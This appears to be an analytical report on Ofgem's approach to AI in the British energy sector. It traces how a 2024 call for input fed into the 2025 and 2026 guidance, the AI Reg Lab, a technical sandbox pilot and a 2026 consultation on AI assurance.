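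Participants disagreed about how much companies should tell them. Most thought the sector had a duty to be open about when it was using AI, especially in customer service and emails. Some, mainly those who were older or less confident with technology, said that a notice at every interaction would worry them more than not knowing. The report's compromise is to make the information available, for example on a web page, without necessarily sending it to customers. This is a weak form of transparency, because customers would have to think to look for the page, and it falls short of the openness Ofgem had suggested in the call.

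### Smart grids

Only one of the twelve scenarios was about the networks, although Ofgem had argued in the call that the most valuable uses of AI involved the whole energy system. In this scenario, AI predicts demand, brings renewable energy onto the grid, helps with maintenance and makes sure supply meets demand.

Participants readily accepted the idea, though many found it vague and remote from their daily lives. They expected less waste, more renewable energy and lower bills, although lower bills were not part of the scenario. The description listed the system's intended benefits but left out what would happen if it failed, whereas the scenario on redress began with an unusually high bill. Some of the difference in enthusiasm may come from the wording.

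Participants raised the possibility of failure. "If this all works then it's great. If it doesn't? Then it's catastrophic," said one in Wales. People feared that hackers or faults would cut off the supply, which they considered more serious than anything that could go wrong in other sectors. They were concerned about the consequences of a power cut, much as in the last column of Ofgem's risk matrix, and had no particular view on whether AI made one more or less likely than manual operation did.

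Participants wanted human checks at every stage of the grid's operation and the ability to override the AI quickly. An engineer can read a maintenance plan before approving it, but if a system continually adjusts supply and demand, requiring a person to approve each adjustment would remove much of the benefit. Oversight of such a system would probably have to mean setting limits in advance, watching for trouble and being able to switch to manual control.

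## How the call fed into Ofgem's guidance and later work

Ofgem published its strategic approach to AI on 30 April 2024, while the call was still open. In it, Ofgem restated its view that the sector could rely on existing law, so it had already given the government its position before the call closed.

Ofgem published when it did because of the government's deadline, and the regulators' replies appear together in the UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI*. Ofgem's document was high-level and not binding, and the trade magazine Utility Week had described it in advance as an "interim" strategy. Publishing early did little harm if Ofgem was still willing to change its mind.

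Ofgem still considered the regulatory framework "appropriate to govern the use of AI" in both editions of its guidance, from May 2025 and May 2026. The replies to the call may have supported that view, or may not have been enough to change it.

### From five principles to four aims

Ofgem published draft guidance on 13 December 2024, almost seven months after the call closed. Ofgem described the draft as a roadmap to the existing rules and said it "builds on" the call and the strategic approach. Building on the call could mean using Ofgem's own analysis in it, the replies, or both.

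In the draft, Ofgem turned the government's five AI principles into four aims: the use of AI should be safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. Ofgem reasoned that some of the five principles were outcomes, while others were part of an outcome or a means of achieving one. For example, fair treatment is an outcome that customers can experience, while a board's oversight of AI is a means of preventing harm. The final guidance has the same four aims.

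| Government principle | Where it went in the 2025 guidance |
|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Two separate aims, safety and security |
| Transparency and explainability | Mainly part of fairness |
| Fairness | An aim of its own |
| Accountability and governance | A means to all four aims, with its own chapter |
| Contestability and redress | A matter for governance, and a remedy for unfair treatment |
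| No equivalent | Environmental sustainability |

Ofgem's guidance weakened the government's contestability principle more than the others. In it, Ofgem tells companies to consider the need for redress, and lists access to "any necessary redress" among the measures for customers whom a company has treated unfairly. The government's principle had no legal force, but it also covered a risk of harm, so it gave a clearer claim to a customer who thinks a decision is wrong but cannot yet show that it was unfair.

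Ofgem itself added environmental sustainability, which it had raised in question 9 of the call. This is one of the clearer links between the two documents, but the main passage on sustainability lacks detail. Ofgem says AI is likely to use a lot of electricity and recommends good practice in policies, governance and risk management, but does not suggest how a company should measure its consumption.

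### The consultation on the draft

Ofgem asked whether the existing framework was adequate and whether the good practice in the draft was sufficient. It held two online sessions in January 2025 and closed the consultation on 7 February.

This time Ofgem named the respondents. The list has 42 names, including the large energy suppliers, network companies, Microsoft UK, IBM, the Health and Safety Executive and four universities. Citizens Advice appears to be the only consumer group. Some companies in the same corporate group, such as Scottish Power and SP Energy Networks, responded separately, so the list represents fewer than 42 independent interests.

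Ofgem reported "broad support" for the guidance and its focus on outcomes. A minority of respondents were critical, and they did not all want the same thing. Some wanted less prescription, while others wanted more specific responsibilities for regulated companies. Ofgem listed four complaints:

- The definition of AI was vague and could include things that are not AI.
- The scope and status of the guidance were unclear.
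- The regulatory framework might not be suitable for the challenges of AI.
- The draft did not explicitly cover some areas, such as the responsibilities of third parties and companies without a licence.

Energy UK found the "good practice" prescriptive and worried about uneven enforcement. These concerns are connected because, if it is unclear whether a practice is advice or a requirement, Ofgem could treat two companies differently for doing the same thing.

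### Did Ofgem "fully address" the criticism?

Ofgem said it had "fully addressed" the issues by revising the guidance. The final text of 20 May 2025 supports this only in part.

Ofgem kept the National Cyber Security Centre's broad definition of AI. It added that AI differs from other software in that nobody can fully test or completely explain it, for reasons such as its dependence on training data or the complexity of its task. This distinction works for a large neural network but not for a simple statistical model that forecasts demand from past data, which an engineer can explain completely even though it depends on its training data. It also fits badly with the call, in which Ofgem had expressly counted rule-based systems as AI.

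The status of the guidance is clearer than it was in the draft. Ofgem replaced the heading "Expectation" with "Good practice", and says in the introduction that these practices "supplement and support" the existing rules. But the introduction does not explain whether Ofgem would treat a departure from good practice as evidence of a licence breach, which is probably what a supplier's lawyers would most want to know.

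Ofgem mostly repeated its conclusion about whether the framework was suitable, but said its approach might change as the technology developed. In the foreword, Jonathan Brearley wrote that Ofgem had "not ruled out going further".

Ofgem addressed the guidance to everyone involved with AI in the sector, including developers, and added an appendix on supply chains. It also made organisations accountable for the consequences of the AI they use. This answers the complaint about coverage, but Ofgem still has little power over developers that ignore the guidance.

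"Fully addressed" is a reasonable description for scope, but a generous one for the definition and the adequacy of the rules. Some respondents wanted less prescription and others wanted more, so no revision could have satisfied them all.

### What survived from the call

Ofgem carried some material from the call into the final guidance with little change. It included having a specialist on the board, a workshop suggestion, as an example of good board governance. It also kept its argument against prescriptive rules.

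Ofgem dropped the sixteen-cell risk matrix. In the chapter on risk, it says only that companies may benefit from using a matrix, and refers them to the National Cyber Security Centre's machine learning principles. Objections in replies to question 5 or comments on the draft might explain the change.

Ofgem did not adopt the consumer duty that Citizens Advice had argued for. It did recommend that suppliers monitor how well their AI controls work and train customer service agents to spot unfair treatment. These recommendations partly overlap with the proposed duty but are not binding.

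In 2024, Ofgem found no match for explainability in existing rules. The second edition of its guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), published on 13 May, gives the subject much more attention. After holding workshops on explainability in January and February 2026, Ofgem added a governance practice on transparency and explainability, definitions of both terms and an appendix. It also lists new passages on explaining forecasts, on grid management and on "black boxes", systems whose inner workings are hidden from their users. Ofgem said it made these changes because of the growing use of AI in customer service, pricing and automated decisions.

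These additions are still good practice, not licence conditions. A supplier that cannot explain an AI decision may be breaching data protection law or its duty to treat customers fairly, but Ofgem has not created a separate duty to explain AI decisions.

### What became of the recommendations

| Recommendation in April 2024 | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Set up an AI Best Practice Cross Industry Forum | No sign of it in Ofgem's lists of its AI work |
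| Consider collusion, with the competition authority and foreign regulators | No published result found |
| Make sure regulators consider how British AI rules fit with those abroad | General engagement on best practice, and references to international standards |
| Consider liability in long supply chains | Guidance on supply chains, with the company that uses AI accountable for it |
| Consider new regulatory tools | AI Reg Lab running, and a technical sandbox approved |
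| Develop guidance | Editions in May 2025 and May 2026 |

Ofgem made the most progress on the guidance and the new tools, which it could deliver largely on its own. Both editions of the guidance list the steps Ofgem has taken on AI, and neither list includes the forum. Ofgem's workshops and online sessions may have served some of the same purposes, but a standing forum would have brought the same people together regularly.

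The lack of a visible result on collusion matters more, because collusion was Ofgem's main market-level concern. Private talks may have taken place. The Competition and Markets Authority has since worked on algorithmic collusion across the economy, and Ofgem may reasonably have left the subject to the specialists there. But Ofgem knows the electricity market better than they do, and it has not published an explanation for companies of how it would recognise tacit collusion between trading algorithms.

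In the call, Ofgem had raised the possibility of a conflict between British guidance and a stricter foreign law. Ofgem reports engaging with "national and international stakeholders", and the guidance refers to standards such as ISO 42001, on managing AI systems. A common standard can help a company that works in several countries, but it does not resolve such a conflict.

Ofgem has consistently said that energy companies remain responsible for the AI they buy, so it will pursue them if that AI fails. How a company and its AI supplier should share the cost of a failure depends on their contract and the general law.

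### The AI Reg Lab

The AI Reg Lab is the kind of regulatory tool that Ofgem had said it would consider, although Ofgem's 2024 recommendations did not mention it. It is a table-top exercise in which applicants, in Ofgem's words, "stress test" real or hypothetical uses of AI against the guidance and the wider rules, without running the software. A panel of independent AI and regulatory experts takes part.

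Ofgem scheduled the first two sessions for 13 and 25 February 2025 to test the draft guidance. The consultation had closed by then, so respondents could not comment on the results, but Ofgem could still use them in the final version. Since October 2025 it has held a lab about every four months.

In February 2026, participants in Ofgem's AI Reg Lab discussed AI in critical infrastructure. They emphasised that companies gain the benefits of AI only after they have demonstrably met safety and security expectations, according to Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab February 2026* (2026). The July lab covered AI in decisions on investment and capital allocation, according to *Ofgem AI Reg Lab* by the Association of Meter Operators, a trade body. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (2026) concludes that decisions should be "human-led, AI-assisted". Ofgem says it is considering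 the themes in its regular review of the guidance.

Few people would disagree with these findings. Ofgem anonymises them and generalises any examples, which probably helps companies speak openly. But this means other companies learn little about how a particular licence condition applies to a particular system, which is the sort of question the lab exists to explore.

### The AI technical sandbox

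Of the recommendations, the sandbox can be traced most closely from proposal to decision. In July 2025 Ofgem published a separate call for input, *AI Technical Sandbox* (2025), asking whether there was enough need for it.

Two months after publishing guidance intended to make the rules clearer, Ofgem wrote that many innovators were uncertain how existing energy regulation applied to AI, for example on the use of data, transparency and accountability. This shows that companies needed more than rules that covered AI in law. It does not prove that the rules are inadequate, since a rule can apply to AI and still leave a company unsure what to do.

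The call closed on 18 September 2025 with 35 responses. Ofgem summarised them in its next consultation, *AI Technical Sandbox*, published on 26 January 2026. The vast majority supported a sandbox, though some thought existing schemes might be enough, and respondents disagreed about who should be eligible. The summary is under two pages long, but it gives the number of responses, the types of respondent and the main disagreements, none of which is public for the 2024 call.

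The January consultation drew 32 responses. On 3 June 2026, Ofgem announced in its *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026) that it would go ahead with a 12-month pilot, broadly as proposed. It named 23 respondents who had agreed to publication, none of them a consumer group.

Under the planned pilot, an energy company will apply with a defined use of AI, and Ofgem will consider whether the test would be useful to the sector, address an unclear rule and avoid giving anyone an unfair commercial advantage. The company will then test the system in an environment separate from live operations, so a failure cannot affect customers or the energy supply. It can use representative, anonymised or synthetic (artificially generated) data, which lets it test the system on rare events that may hardly appear in its records. Afterwards, the company will evaluate the system against criteria agreed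 beforehand, and Ofgem will publish general lessons.

A successful test does not count as regulatory approval, and the sandbox does not relax any rules. Ofgem has a separate Energy Regulation Sandbox, which allows live trials with some regulatory flexibility.

Respondents disagreed most clearly about start-ups. Some wanted technology companies to be able to lead a project, but Ofgem restricted this to licensees, market participants and operators of essential services, with technology companies as partners, because it wanted a lead company it could hold accountable. The drawback is that a start-up with a promising system must first find an energy company to sponsor it.

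Ofgem's reason is not conclusive. In the January consultation, Ofgem acknowledged that some market participants are not licensees and said it would oversee them through the terms of participation. It could presumably have bound a software developer in the same way. But an energy company has better access to operational data, and it is sensible to be cautious in a small first pilot.

Ofgem planned to open applications for its sandbox in late autumn 2026, start testing in early 2027 and publish the lessons by the end of that year. No launch announcement had turned up by early December 2026. Even if Ofgem keeps to the plan, testing will start almost three years after it first suggested a sandbox.

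### The 2026 call on AI assurance

Ofgem opened another call for input, *AI assurance* (2026), on 17 June and closed it on 12 August. AI assurance means testing, evaluating and governing AI systems so that other people can have justified confidence in them. It can include bias tests before launch, monitoring during use and audits by an outside firm.

The call also shows that the use of AI has spread. Ofgem says companies are increasingly using it in demand forecasting, system balancing, network planning, maintenance, trading, pricing, customer service, support for vulnerable customers and billing. In 2024 it listed balancing, network planning and identifying vulnerable customers as projects, and autonomous trading as a future use. The new list has no figures, and "trading" may include tools that only advise a human trader, so the list is better evidence of the range of uses than of their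 scale.

Companies' checks on AI have apparently not kept up. Ofgem reported that its early discussions had shown uneven approaches to assurance, few methods for monitoring AI in real time and no shared understanding of what evidence is sufficient. In its response, *Ofgem AI Assurance Call for Input*, the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors also described uneven practice and said some firms were unsure where they used AI. The institute's members do this kind of checking, so it would benefit from more of it, but firms that don't know where they use AI cannot test all of it.

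Ofgem had admitted in 2024 that breaches are difficult to detect, and assurance could help with this. If a supplier regularly tests whether its software treats different groups of customers fairly, Ofgem can ask for the records. This resembles one part of the consumer duty that Citizens Advice had proposed, but Ofgem proposed no new requirement in the assurance call. Companies that are already careful seem the most likely to follow voluntary guidance, while the breaches Ofgem would miss are probably at other companies.

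Ofgem also replaced the yes-or-no questions of 2024 with open ones, such as which risks are hardest to assess and what evidence is most useful. It promised to publish the number of confidential responses.

Ofgem had expected to consult in early 2027 if the case for assurance guidance was strong. It has already opened that consultation, *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, which proposes introducing good practice guidance. The UK government also asked where the sector might need government action, including on "regulatory clarity", in its call for evidence *Vision for an AI enabled clean energy system*, which ran from 8 September to 6 November 2026.
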